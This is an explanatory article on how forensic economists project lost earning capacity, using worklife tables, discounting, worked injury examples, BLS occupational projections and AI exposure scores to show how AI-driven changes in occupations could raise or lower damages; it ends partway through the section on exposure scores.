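# Projecting lifetime earning capacity when AI may change occupations

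## Earning capacity and how it is projected

Earning capacity is what a person is able to earn from work, given their skills, training and health. When an injury reduces it, courts estimate the loss in money, and whoever caused the injury owes the difference between what the person could have earned without the injury and what they can still earn. Insurers make similar estimates when they set premiums and reserves for such claims. Pension funds need a related estimate, because many of the pensions they owe depend on how their members' pay will grow. All of these estimates reach decades ahead. For example, someone injured at 35 in 2026 might otherwise have worked into the 2050s.

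Experts usually estimate earning capacity from past patterns. They start with the person's recent pay, raise it at about the rate wages have grown in the past, and assume the person would have spent as much time in work as similar people have. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes each of these steps less reliable because it may change, within a single working life, which tasks employers pay people to do and how much they pay for them.

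### What a person could earn and what they would earn

Earning capacity differs from expected earnings, which are the probability-weighted average of what the person would have earned. The two are nearly equal for someone who works full time in the best-paid job open to them, but earning capacity is higher for someone who has chosen to earn less than they could.

In an invented example, an accountant could earn $80,000 a year full time. After the birth of a child she halves her hours and earns $40,000, and her husband's pay covers the rest. An injury then leaves her unable to work at all. Her expected earnings depend on how long she would have stayed part time. If she would certainly have done so for ten years, and then had a 60% chance of going back full time, her expected earnings are $40,000 a year for ten years and $64,000 a year after that. Her earning capacity is $80,000 a year throughout,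 because until the injury she was always able to do full-time accounting work. A gap like this between the two estimates is typical of such cases, even before anyone makes a forecast about the labour market.

*Worklife Expectancy and Earning Capacity in Personal Injury Cases* (Gilbert, 2018) gives families in which a husband supports his wife at home as an important historical reason for the capacity standard. A housewife with no wage can usually stay at home only because of her husband's earnings, and without them she would probably have to work. If a court counted only the wages she would actually have earned, the person who injured her would pay less because her husband had been supporting her. *Issues in assessing future lost earning capacity* (Mills, 2016) explains that in California a plaintiff needs no work history, and the courts' test is what she could have earned. Other courts use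 expected earnings, so an economist should find out at the start of a case which measure the claim uses, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Forensic economics and the calculation of personal-injury damages* advises.

Gilbert quotes two definitions of earning capacity by Horner and Slesnick, who are forensic economists, meaning that they prepare evidence for courts. In 1999 they defined it as the expected earnings of a worker who sets out to earn as much as possible. In 2017 they changed this to a worker who maximises the present value of all future earnings. The change matters for a person in training, who earns little now in order to earn more later. Under both definitions, capacity is an average over uncertain outcomes. An estimate has to allow for death, illness and unemployment, which can stop even someone who wants to work as much as possible, but it makes no deduction for time off that a person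 would have chosen to take.

### The vocational expert and the economist

In American cases, two experts often divide the work. A vocational expert, commonly a rehabilitation counsellor, determines which jobs the person could do before the injury, which they can do now, and what those jobs pay locally. An economist then converts the yearly differences in earnings into one sum payable today.

Mills gives an example in which the experts' work was clearly separate from the jury's. A girl with a shoulder injury from birth had lost no mental ability and could reach any level of education. The vocational expert thought the injury would close some jobs to her at every level, but fewer at the higher levels, where less of the work is physical. The economist calculated a separate loss for each level of education, and the jury had to decide how far she would have gone at school.

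In a harder example, Mills describes a construction worker who can no longer raise his hands above his shoulders. If a third of building work is overhead, he may have lost a third of his earning capacity, or all of it if employers always choose someone who can do all of the work. The economist can calculate either figure, but Mills considers the choice between them a question about hiring, outside the economist's expertise. AI raises questions for both the vocational expert, who assesses which jobs will stay open to a person, and the economist, who projects how fast pay will grow.

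Both experts have to apply the same concept before and after the injury. If they compare the most a person could have earned with what that person earns now, they overstate the loss of anyone who has since chosen easier work. The loss can also be zero, as in the LSU Law Center's example of a plaintiff who retrained for a better-paid job because of the injury.

### The standard calculation

Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025), in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, describe what they call the standard method. For each future year the economist multiplies the income the person could expect by the chance that they would be working. That chance is the product of three others: the chance of surviving the year, the chance of being in the labour force (working or looking for work), and the chance of having a job. Where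 the injury has changed the person's chances of working, the economist does this once for the life without the injury and once for the life with it, and takes the difference:

Loss = sum over future years *t* of (*p*ₜ × *U*ₜ − *q*ₜ × *R*ₜ) ÷ (1 + *i*)ᵗ

Here *U*ₜ is the person's uninjured earnings in year *t*, projected as if the injury had not happened (American experts call these "but-for" earnings). *R*ₜ is the residual earning capacity, what the person can still earn after the injury. The chance of working in that year is *p*ₜ without the injury and *q*ₜ with it, and *i* is the interest rate.

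Most of the steps are easier to follow in a single case with illustrative figures. A 35-year-old warehouse worker earns $50,000 a year. After a back injury, he can do only a desk job, which pays $40,000.

The economist begins with base pay, which is straightforward to establish for an employee with several years of tax records. For a child or a student, who has no earnings record, economists commonly use census averages for people with a given level of education. The warehouse worker's base pay is $50,000 without the injury and $40,000 with it, so he loses $10,000 a year.

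Fringe benefits come next, mainly medical insurance and the employer's pension contributions. Allen and colleagues point out that the pay figure already includes sick days and holidays, so counting them again would inflate the loss. The base case leaves out benefits, which is a large simplification. If both employers paid benefits worth 20% of wages, the loss would rise by a fifth. If only the warehouse paid them, the yearly loss would double.

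The economist then estimates how pay would have changed with age, a pattern called the age-earnings profile. Pay usually climbs steeply for younger workers, levels off, and often falls towards the end of a working life. The base case uses a flat profile for both jobs. Small departures from that change the loss a great deal, because the loss is the difference between two much larger amounts. For example, if experience made desk pay grow half a percentage point a year faster than warehouse pay, the loss over 27 years would be more than a quarter smaller.

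Apart from age, pay rises because wages in general rise, with prices and with productivity. The economist has to add this growth and then take interest off again, since a sum paid today can earn interest until the worker needs it. The two adjustments pull in opposite directions, and it is convenient to merge them into a net discount rate:

*r* = (1 + *i*) ÷ (1 + *g*) − 1

where *g* is the yearly growth of earnings. With interest at 4% and wage growth at 3%, *r* is 0.97%, or roughly the difference between the two. The base case uses 1%. Inflation has to be in both rates or in neither, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* lists a mismatch between them among the points for judges to check. Some experts assume that growth and interest cancel exactly, which makes the net rate zero.

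The last ingredient is worklife expectancy, the average number of years that a person of a given age, sex and education will spend in the labour force. In the warehouse worker's case it is 27 years. The economist can now replace the year-by-year chances of working with 27 years of certain work, and the long sum shrinks to a short formula:

Loss = (*U* − *R*) × [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴺ] ÷ *r*

*N* is the worklife expectancy, and the part after the multiplication sign is the annuity factor, which is today's value of $1 a year for *N* years. For 27 years at a net rate of 1%, the factor is 23.56. His uninjured earnings are therefore worth about $1,178,000 today, and his residual earning capacity is worth about $942,400. The loss is $10,000 × 23.56, or about $235,600. The loss would be $270,000 at a net rate of zero and about $207,100 at 2%.

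Treating 27 expected years of work as 27 unbroken years is an approximation. Skoog and Ciecka (2006), in *Allocation of Worklife Expectancy and the Analysis of Front and Uniform Loading*, describe worklife expectancy as an index number that represents an array of numbers, and a calculation that used the array would be more precise. If the worker's 27 years were instead spread evenly over the 32 years until he turned 67, his loss would be about $230,100, only about $5,500 less than if he worked them all at the start. At a low net discount rate, the timing of work makes little difference as long as the yearly loss stays the same throughout.

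### Worklife tables and the Markov model

*Evolution of Worklife Expectancy Measurement* (Skoog and Ciecka, 2016) calls worklife expectancy the counterpart of life expectancy. According to Gilbert, economists in the 1970s commonly assumed that an injured person would have worked until a fixed retirement age. This overstated most losses, because people die, fall ill, lose jobs and leave the labour force before that age. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had published worklife tables since the 1950s, and in 1982 it rebuilt them on a Markov model. Ciecka, in *Worklife in a Markov Model with Full-time and Part-time Activity*, calls this model the current paradigm among forensic economists. The Bureau published its last tables in the 1980s, and forensic economists have updated them since. *The Markov Model of Labor Force Activity 2012-17* (Skoog, Ciecka and Krueger, 2019) gives figures by age,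 sex and education.

In the usual model a person is in one of three states: active (in the labour force), inactive, or dead. The probability of moving to another state or staying in the same one each year depends only on the person's age, sex, education and current state. Suppose, again using invented round numbers, that an active man in his thirties has a 95% chance of being active a year later, a 4.8% chance of being inactive and a 0.2% chance of having died, and that an inactive man has a 40% chance of being active a year later. A man who is active at 35 is then active at 36 with probability 0.95. He can be active at 37 either by staying in the labour force both years, with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or by leaving and coming back, with probability 0.048 × 0.40 = 0.0192, for a total of 0.9217. The economist repeats this step to the end of life, using new probabilities at each age,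 and adds up the yearly probabilities of being active to get approximately the worklife expectancy.

*Worklife and Unemployment* (Rosenbaum and Jayanetti, 2021) explains how the probabilities are estimated from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 American households. Interviewers question each household for four months, stop for eight, and return for four more, so researchers can compare a person's answers a year apart. For people of a given age and labour force state, they calculate the share in each state a year later and adjust for the chance of death using official life tables. They then smooth the results across neighbouring ages with a seven-year moving average.

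A worklife expectancy is a mean, and individual working lives vary widely around it. Skoog and Ciecka (2004), in *Parameter Uncertainty in the Estimation of the Markov Model*, calculated the full distribution of years of activity. For men active at 35, the mean was 25.03 further years and the standard deviation was 7.59. One man in ten would be active for 14.4 years or fewer, and one in ten for 33.3 years or more. At the warehouse worker's $10,000 a year, those two outcomes are worth about $133,600 and $282,100, and the model cannot predict which is closer to his own.

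Skoog and Ciecka compared this scatter with the sampling error, which comes from surveying only part of the population. They generated 2,500 artificial samples from the estimated probabilities and recalculated the table each time. The standard error of the mean at age 35 was 0.19 years, compared with 7.59 for the scatter. They offered the result as a known error rate, which American judges look for when deciding whether to admit a method as evidence. That rate measures only how accurately the survey captured people's movements in the years it covered, so it leaves out any error from those movements changing by the 2040s.

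"Active" also includes unemployed people, so an economist might expect the tables to overstate years of paid work. Rosenbaum and Jayanetti tested this with data from 2009 to 2018 by splitting the active state into employed and unemployed. For a 40-year-old woman with a high school education, the usual model gave 16.28 active years and the new one gave 15.75 years with a job. For people who started out employed, the two figures were within 4% of each other in 97% of the combinations of age, sex and education. They concluded that economists can often use the standard tables without adjusting for unemployment. However, their comparison excludes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no job exists for them. Their example of someone at risk of this is a 58-year-old factory worker with few transferable skills whose industry is moving production abroad. If AI were to shrink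 an occupation quickly, its older workers could be in much the same position, and the result would not apply to them.

### Where the past enters

Nearly every input to the warehouse worker's $235,600 depends on some feature of the labour market staying as it has been.

| Input | Usual evidence | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | Tax records, local wage surveys | Both jobs go on existing, and keep their place in the range of wages |
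| Fringe benefits | The employer's present plans | Employers go on offering similar benefits |
| Age-earnings profile | Pay of younger and older workers in one survey | Today's 35-year-olds will earn at 55 what today's 55-year-olds earn, apart from general wage growth |
| Wage growth | Averages for the whole economy over past decades | Pay in both occupations keeps up with the average |
| Worklife expectancy | Movements in and out of the labour force in recent years | People of each age go on entering and leaving at the same rates |
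| Interest rate | Current bond yields or past averages | With current yields, nothing about the past |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) described the results in its worklife tables as synthetic because they combine the behaviour of people of all ages in one year instead of following a group of people through life. Such a table gives the working life of an imaginary person who passes through every age under the conditions of the survey year. The Bureau's *Revised worklife tables reflect 1979-80 experience* (1985) uses data from 1979 and 1980, which the Bureau judged the most viable period until it could update the tables again. These tables predict real working lives correctly only if people keep entering the labour force, leaving it and dying at the rates of the survey years.

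Cushing and Rosenbaum found that the yearly probabilities of entering and leaving the workforce changed for both sexes between 1980 and 2010. They also compared worklives calculated from a single period with worklives calculated by following people born at the same time. The single-period method may have misestimated worklives, particularly for men with little education and women with college degrees. Clement (2019), in *The good old days?*, reports research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis which found that less-educated Americans born in the 1960s fared much worse than those born twenty years earlier, partly because of changes in wages. Projecting the younger group's pay from the older group's would therefore have overestimated it. These changes in work patterns and earnings came before the present generation of AI, over decades in which computers and foreign trade were also altering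 work, so the assumption that the future resembles the past was already doubtful for some groups.

Economists can reduce the problem by choosing their data period carefully. Skoog, Ciecka and Krueger (2011) pooled five years of data, 2005 to 2009, for reasons that included recency, the business cycle and trends. The pool held 471,722 observations, according to the review *Socioeconomic differences in working life expectancy*. A larger and more recent sample gives a better picture of the present, but it can't include changes that have not yet happened.

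### From the average to the individual

A court has to apply worklife tables that describe groups to one person. Lawyers and statisticians call this the problem of reasoning from the general to the individual. The tables do not separate workers by occupation, so a 35-year-old man with a high school education has the same worklife expectancy whether he drives a forklift or sells insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noted in 1985 that estimates by occupation were in particular demand. The lack of such estimates matters more when AI may change work, because its effects are likely to differ most between occupations.

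The standard tables also leave out work history. Shibata, an economist at the University of Chicago, found that a simple Markov model, which considers only a worker's current status, does not fit the data on movements between jobs, unemployment and inactivity. *Expected Labor Force Activity and Retirement Behavior* identifies two consecutive years out of the labour force, especially in middle age, as a key indicator of how much a person will work later. Gilbert points out that the tables average in people who chose to stay at home, so they are inadequate when a plaintiff's earning capacity is at issue. He proposes starting from a normal retirement age and subtracting only the risk of being unable to work, for reasons such as death, disability or unemployment. His figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that the two approaches can differ by years for a young person and by little for someone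 near retirement.

Robinson and Spruance go further in *Future Work Propensity* and want the expert to combine the tables with clinical judgment about twelve factors, including the person's past work, domestic duties and medical outlook, local labour demand, and economic trends. The expert could account for AI under economic trends. The result would be what they call a "range of reality" instead of a single number. They are right to object to projecting one person's future from a group average alone, but their remedy has weaker support, since they say they arrived at the twelve factors by brainstorming from their caseloads. Research comparing statistical prediction with clinicians' judgment has mostly found the statistics at least as accurate, and an expert paid by one side has reasons to depart from the average in the direction that helps that side. American courts generally follow the standard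 tables unless there is good evidence against them, and English courts start from a published set of multipliers, the Ogden Tables.

Judgment improves with practice when people find out whether they were right, but people using either approach almost never do. Most claims settle, the award is usually a single payment, and no court follows the plaintiff for the next 27 years to compare his pay with the projection. Even a court that tried could check only half of it, because the warehouse worker's desk earnings will one day be on record but what he would have earned uninjured never will be. Researchers can test worklife tables against what groups of people went on to do, as Cushing and Rosenbaum did, but that takes decades. Even that kind of test isn't available for a vocational expert's opinion that a certain job would have stayed open to a certain person.

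## Why AI can raise one person's loss and lower another's

The warehouse worker's loss of $235,600 is the difference between his uninjured earnings of about $1,178,000 and his residual earnings of about $942,400. A forecast that AI will cut pay could therefore raise or lower his loss, depending on how much it reduces each amount.

Write *V*ᵤ for the present value of uninjured earnings and *V*ᵣ for that of residual earnings. If AI lowers the first by a fraction *a* and the second by a fraction *b*, then

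New loss = (1 − *a*) × *V*ᵤ − (1 − *b*) × *V*ᵣ = old loss − *a* × *V*ᵤ + *b* × *V*ᵣ

When uninjured and residual earnings fall by the same proportion, the loss shrinks by that proportion, so a 10% fall in both reduces the warehouse worker's claim to about $212,000. A 10% fall in residual earnings alone raises the original claim by about $94,200, or 40%. A 10% fall in uninjured earnings alone lowers the original claim by $117,800, or half.

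The effects are this large because the loss is a small difference between two much larger earnings figures. Each 1% change in residual earnings changes this claim by 4%, and each 1% change in uninjured earnings changes it by 5%. If the desk job paid $45,000 instead of $40,000, the figures would be 9% and 10%. In an example from the LSU Law Center, a head injury leaves a surgeon fit only for labouring. He could have earned $200,000 a year and can now earn $5,000, so a 1% fall in surgeons' earnings would reduce his claim by only about 1%. An assumption about AI changes a claim by the largest percentage when the injured person can still do a job that pays nearly as well as the old one.

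### Two mirror cases

Suppose, for illustration, that from the eleventh year AI keeps desk pay 25% below the base case and manual pay does not change. At a net discount rate of 1%, the annuity factor of 23.56 is the sum of 9.47 for the first ten years and 14.09 for the remaining seventeen.

The warehouse worker, who can now do only a desk job, loses $10,000 a year for ten years, then $20,000 a year once desk pay falls. His total loss is about $376,500 ($94,700 plus $281,800), 60% more than if desk pay had not fallen. If the fall came ten years later, his loss would be about $290,700.

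A desk worker of the same age also earns $50,000, until an injury leaves her unable to concentrate for long and able to do only manual work at $40,000. Without any effect from AI, her loss is the same $235,600. If AI lowers desk pay to $37,500 after ten years, she loses $10,000 a year until then, but afterward she earns more in manual work than her old job would have paid.

| Injured person | Yearly pay without the injury | Yearly pay with the injury | Loss |
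|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker, no AI effect | $50,000 | $40,000 | $235,600 |
| Warehouse worker, desk pay falls | $50,000 | $40,000, then $30,000 | $376,500 |
| Desk worker, desk pay falls | $50,000, then $37,500 | $40,000 | $94,700, or $59,500 if later gains count against her |

The choice between the last two figures depends on whether the court is measuring expected earnings or earning capacity. If it is measuring expected earnings, and she would certainly have stayed in her desk job, the later years show a gain of $2,500 a year and the total is $59,500. If it is measuring earning capacity, $94,700 is the better answer, because without the injury she could have taken the same manual job as soon as it paid more than her own. Her uninjured capacity from year 11 is therefore $40,000, and those years show neither a loss nor a gain. On the capacity measure, an injury can leave someone better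 off only if it gives them access to a job they could not have taken before, for example through insurer-funded training.

### Adaptability as part of earning capacity

The $376,500 estimate of the warehouse worker's loss also depends on him staying in a $30,000 desk job for seventeen years. If his back allowed him to move to another job at $34,000, his loss would be about $320,100. A person's earning capacity is the value of the best series of jobs open to them, including jobs they could train for. An injury reduces the number of jobs open to them, and AI may change what each one pays. The two jobs that a vocational expert names are only a starting point for estimating the loss.

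The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Stevedore Co. v. Rambo* (1997) shows how an injury can remove a worker's fallback jobs without reducing current pay. John Rambo hurt his back and leg working on the docks in 1980 and received compensation under a federal statute. He later trained as a crane operator and earned about three times his old pay, so his employer asked to end the payments. The Court described disability as "the product of injury and opportunities in the job market". It held that a worker in his position should keep a nominal award, which can be raised later, if there is a significant possibility that his earning capacity will fall below his pre-injury wages. In the Court's simplified illustration, Rambo has a 75% chance of keeping a $60,000 crane job and a 25% chance of a layoff that leaves him with nothing, because his injuries rule out heavier work. This puts his earning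 capacity at $45,000. If automation raised the chance of a layoff to 50%, his capacity would fall to $30,000, while a healthy crane operator could still go back to loading ships.

Danish records suggest how much the ability to retrain can affect earnings after an injury. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) followed people injured in accidents at work between 1995 and 2017 and found a lasting fall of about 40% in their earnings. In Denmark, only some vocational qualifications lead directly to a degree course. A carpenter can enter a degree in construction architecture, for example, but a landscape gardener must first finish high school. By comparing similar workers on either side of this rule, the economists estimated that those who retrained earned 25% more than before their injuries. Without access to a degree, such workers ended up on disability benefits. A carpenter and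 a gardener with the same back injury can therefore have very different residual capacities.

However, few people retrain. Even among workers with direct access, only about 13% had enrolled in a degree ten years after the accident. The American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), which summarises the published version of the study, gives rates of about 30% for workers in their twenties and thirties, 7% for those in their forties, and almost none for those over 50. It also reports that about a third of middle-aged workers could profitably have retrained. An expert estimating expected earnings for a 45-year-old would use a retraining rate near 7%. A defendant arguing from earning capacity would cite the one-third figure, since capacity includes what a person could do but chooses not to. That argument is weaker if money or distance stops people from retraining, and weaker still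 outside Denmark, which has free tuition and gives injured students an income. The data also end in 2017, so they cannot show whether AI will reduce pay in the cognitive jobs that these workers moved into.

American evidence offers less support for generalising about retraining. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) concludes that success in a federal training programme depended on a person's previous occupation, local labour market and age. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, combined savings, transferable skills, local job density and age into an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope with losing their jobs. AI exposure is a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations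 with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in occupations with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative. A vocational expert might suggest such a desk job for a warehouse worker with a bad back, who would start with less experience than his colleagues.

Retraining can also become harder because other people need it. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models a retraining system with a limited number of places. If the system is just large enough to handle a slow spread of AI, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% when AI spreads slowly and 26% when it spreads quickly. Suppose the warehouse worker's desk job disappears in year 11, and he either leaves work for good or finds another job at $30,000. If his chance of leaving matches these shares, his loss is about $410,300 in the slow case and $486,400 in the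 fast one. The shares come from a model and not from observed careers, but the mechanism is relevant to anyone who must retrain after an injury. A long wait for retraining would lower that person's residual earnings even if AI affected neither the old job nor the new one.

Some things that make a person adaptable, such as savings, age and home town, are the same with or without the injury, so an expert should treat them the same in both projections. The projections should differ only in what the injury changed, such as the ability to lift, concentrate or study.

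### Harder cases

Total disability leaves only one earnings stream to project. If the desk worker could not work at all, her loss in the base case would be her whole uninjured earnings, $1,178,000. The same fall in desk pay, with manual work at $40,000 as her uninjured fallback, would reduce that loss by about $140,900, to $1,037,100. The dollar reduction is the same as in her partial claim, but it is 12% of the award instead of 60%. With no second stream to offset it, an error in her uninjured earnings would change the award by the same amount. AI could also give some people with total disabilities a residual earning capacity, if new tools let them do paid work that they cannot do now.

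A child has no occupation for AI to affect. In the UK Supreme Court's *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), negligence at a girl's birth in 2015 had left her with a severe brain injury and a life expectancy of 29 years. The parties agreed that she would otherwise have worked until she was 68, in 2083. The court held, by four to one, that she could claim for earnings in the years of life she had lost. The majority reasoned that all future earnings are uncertain, and that judges must do their best with average earnings, actuarial tables and evidence about the family. Lady Rose, dissenting, objected that with no evidence about the child herself, a court has to guess her earning potential from factors such as sex, family background and social class.

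AI adds to that uncertainty, but a forecast that it will shrink one occupation has little bearing on a child's projected earnings, because she would have chosen her work after seeing the decline. They depend on whether average pay across the economy rises or falls, so an expert who starts from average earnings has no reason to deduct anything for the risk to, say, accountants.

A partial injury to a child is more complicated because the loss can depend on how much education the child gets. *Estimating Educational Attainment and Earning Capacity of a Minor Child* (Spizman, 2016) estimates the probability that a child will reach each level of education and the earning capacity at that level. For the girl with the injured shoulder in the case from Mills, more education meant a smaller loss. Suppose her loss is $200,000 if she leaves school at 18 and $50,000 if she earns a degree, and the chance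 of a degree is 60%. Her weighted loss is $110,000. If AI lowered desk pay so far that many graduates turned to physical work, she could not follow them. Her loss with a degree might then be $120,000, and her weighted loss $152,000.

An injury that removes the ability to retrain can lower future earnings even if it doesn't affect current pay. Humlum and colleagues found that workers with permanent brain damage did not go back to education, although such injuries were rare in their data. For example, two people might each still be able to do a $40,000 job that has a 50% chance of disappearing in year 11. If it disappeared, one could retrain for a $34,000 job and the other would never work again. From that year, the first would have expected earnings of $37,000 a year and the second $20,000. Ignoring the cost of retraining, the difference is worth about $239,500 today, which is more than the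 warehouse worker's total loss in the base case.

Sometimes the occupation disappears between the injury and the trial. For losses before trial, the LSU Law Center describes the usual assumption that the plaintiff's earnings would have stayed steady, apart from scheduled promotions and rises. Suppose an office worker earning $50,000 a year suffers a disabling injury three years before trial, and a year later her employer replaces her whole department with software. Assuming steady earnings gives $150,000 over the three years, and stopping her pay when the department closed gives $50,000. Neither figure includes the other work she would have looked for without the injury. If she had a 60% chance of finding a job at $45,000 a year as soon as the department closed, and would otherwise have found nothing before trial, her expected earnings over the three years are $104,000.

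Courts in British Columbia allow this kind of weighting. The province's Court of Appeal explained in *Smith v. Knudsen* (2004), in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, that judges should weigh the likelihood of what would have happened before trial without the injury, because it is no more knowable than the future. A rule that treated anything more likely than not as certain would award her $140,000. Her former colleagues' experience is useful evidence because they lived through something close to her uninjured life.

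### The same future in both streams

In each of these cases, an expert can go wrong by adjusting one earnings stream for AI but not the other. The warehouse worker's lawyer has a reason to stress the threat to desk jobs, and the defendant has a reason to stress warehouse robots. If only desk pay falls by 25% from year 11, the loss is $376,500. If warehouse pay falls by 25% as well, the loss is $200,400. An expert who left out the fall in warehouse pay could therefore raise the award by about $176,000, even with correct arithmetic.

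The projections with and without the injury should use the same assumptions about the spread and timing of AI, the growth of average pay, the interest rate and the weight given to each scenario. The expert can still assume that AI affects desk and warehouse work differently, but should have evidence for that difference.

One objection to adjusting both streams is that evidence often exists for only one. An expert may find several studies of AI in clerical work and none of its effect on local warehouse pay, and guessing at that effect just to treat both streams alike could be worse than making no adjustment. Courts also do not always require a comparison of the two streams. Expert Witness Profiler describes a case in which the defendant, Accurpress, tried to exclude an economist's analysis because it did not compare the plaintiff's earning capacity with his abilities after the injury. The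 court admitted the analysis, calling a comparison helpful but not required. The plaintiff's lawyer had argued that the plaintiff's current job was sheltered and might end early, so his pay there might not reflect his future earnings.

That ruling decided what a jury could hear, but an admissible calculation can still be too high or too low. Leaving warehouse pay on its old path is itself a forecast, because it assumes AI will not affect that pay. An expert without evidence for the second stream can keep that assumption, state it openly, and calculate how wrong it would have to be to matter. For the warehouse worker, a 20% fall in warehouse pay from year 11 would cancel the effect of the fall in desk pay and return his loss to $235,600. The court can then ask both experts how likely a fall of that size is.

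## What occupational forecasts and AI exposure scores can say

An expert estimating how likely pay for desk or warehouse work is to fall needs evidence about particular occupations. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects how many people will work in each occupation ten years ahead, and several groups of researchers have scored occupations for their exposure to AI. These projections and scores are free and cover nearly every job a vocational expert might name, so they are likely to turn up in expert reports, but neither is a forecast of pay.

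### How BLS projects an occupation

BLS publishes new projections every year for about 800 occupations. It uses population projections to estimate the size of the labour force, and then estimates the economy's total output. It divides that output among about 300 industries and estimates how many workers each will need. It then divides each industry's jobs among occupations, allowing for changes in the industry's mix of workers.

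BLS projections mainly account for a technology that saves labour in one occupation at the last step, by lowering that occupation's expected share of industry jobs. Suppose a hypothetical insurance industry has 100,000 jobs and 10% of them are claims adjusters. If the industry grows by 5% but BLS expects the adjusters' share to fall to 9%, their number drops from 10,000 to 9,450, a 5.5% decline.

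*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) judged AI's effects on particular occupations for 2023 to 2033. Insurers already photograph damaged property with drones, and AI can make a first estimate of the payout from the photographs, so BLS projected a 4.4% fall in claims adjusters. For paralegals, it weighed faster document review against continued demand for legal work and projected growth of 1.2%, compared with 4.0% for all occupations. AI is also suited to much of software developers' work, which could reduce the need for them, but cheaper software could lead customers to buy more of it. BLS found no clear evidence that the first effect would outweigh the second and projected growth of 17.9%. A year later, it projected a 5.1% fall for claims adjusters and 0.2% growth for paralegals from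 2024 to 2034.

The bureau adjusts its projections for a new technology only when it has clear evidence of its effect on jobs. In the 2010s it made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

BLS's newest *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. BLS expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group, and to shrink by 4.0%, partly because of AI. It expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, compared with 10.1% in the previous year's projections, and the transportation and warehousing industry to grow by 3.1%.

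On these figures, the injured warehouse worker has moved from a growing industry to a shrinking group of occupations. But a 4% fall in employment over ten years is about 0.4% a year, which employers could achieve by not replacing a few of the workers who leave. That decline would be weak support for the 25% cut in desk pay assumed in the earlier example.

Two BLS assumptions limit what its projections can show about AI. BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so its method cannot project that AI will leave many people without work. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. If AI raised productivity by the same amount in every industry, the method would show higher output and the same number of jobs. BLS could model different gains in different industries, but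 it has no data to base them on. The projections are therefore of little help in a claim that depends on average pay, such as an injured child's.

The BLS projections also cover only part of the warehouse worker's remaining working life. If he was injured in 2026, his 27 expected years of work run to 2053. About 60% of the value of his loss falls after the first ten years, when the projections have ended. An expert could assume that office work will keep shrinking by 4% a decade, which would make it about 10% smaller by 2053, but the BLS method does not support extending the projections that way.

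### How accurate the projections have been

BLS checks its projections after the ten years they cover. For 2014 to 2024, its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS got the direction of change right for occupational groups 86% of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

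BLS did worse on the size of the changes. It projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%. BLS attributes the gap to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic, since its method leaves out the business cycle. It expected two major occupational groups to shrink, and four did.

BLS also compares its projections with a naïve model in which every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. For detailed occupations, the bureau's errors in those shares total 19.6, about 7% less than the naïve model's 21.1. Its projections were more accurate for 475 of 820 occupations. Among the major groups, its largest advantage was in office and administrative support, with an error of 1.44 against 2.07. The naïve model was more accurate for transportation and material moving.

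Earlier checks found much the same. Veneri (1997) reported that the projections for 1995 correctly predicted the direction of change for all nine major groups but were too conservative. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that 50 years of projections had captured broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that BLS has understated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

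Technological change can cause the largest projection errors, even when BLS anticipates it. In the early 2000s, BLS recognised that digital cameras would displace film and adjusted its model for photographic process workers, although past data did not yet show a decline. It projected that their number would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. The number actually fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800, which was nearly three times the projected decline.

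### Five ways to score exposure

Exposure scores deal with AI directly. Most of them use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, abilities and activities involved in about 900 occupations. Researchers judge which of those items AI can handle, then add up the results for each occupation.

**Felten, Raj and Seamans** score occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to AI. They asked about 2,000 people online whether each of ten fast-improving uses of AI, such as reading comprehension, translation and image recognition, was related to each of 52 human abilities. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026), they then weighted the abilities by their importance and prevalence in each job, and rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A score of 1 therefore means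 that an occupation's exposure is well above average, but does not measure the share of its work that AI could do. Lawyers and teachers rank near the top because verbal abilities count heavily.

**Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock** score tasks. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task counts as directly exposed if the model alone could do this, and as exposed through software if someone would first have to build additional tools around the model. The researchers' preferred score for an occupation is

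Exposure = *D* + ½ × *S*

where *D* is the share of tasks directly exposed and *S* is the share exposed through software. For example, a clerk has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for two of them, and six more would need special software. The clerk's exposure is 20% if only direct exposure counts, 80% if all eight tasks count in full, and 50% on the preferred formula. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, trace how widely other researchers have reused these 2023 scores. Their best-known result is that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

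Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang applied the same framework, including the half weight, but used an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for the ratings. They built their score to study the value of companies.

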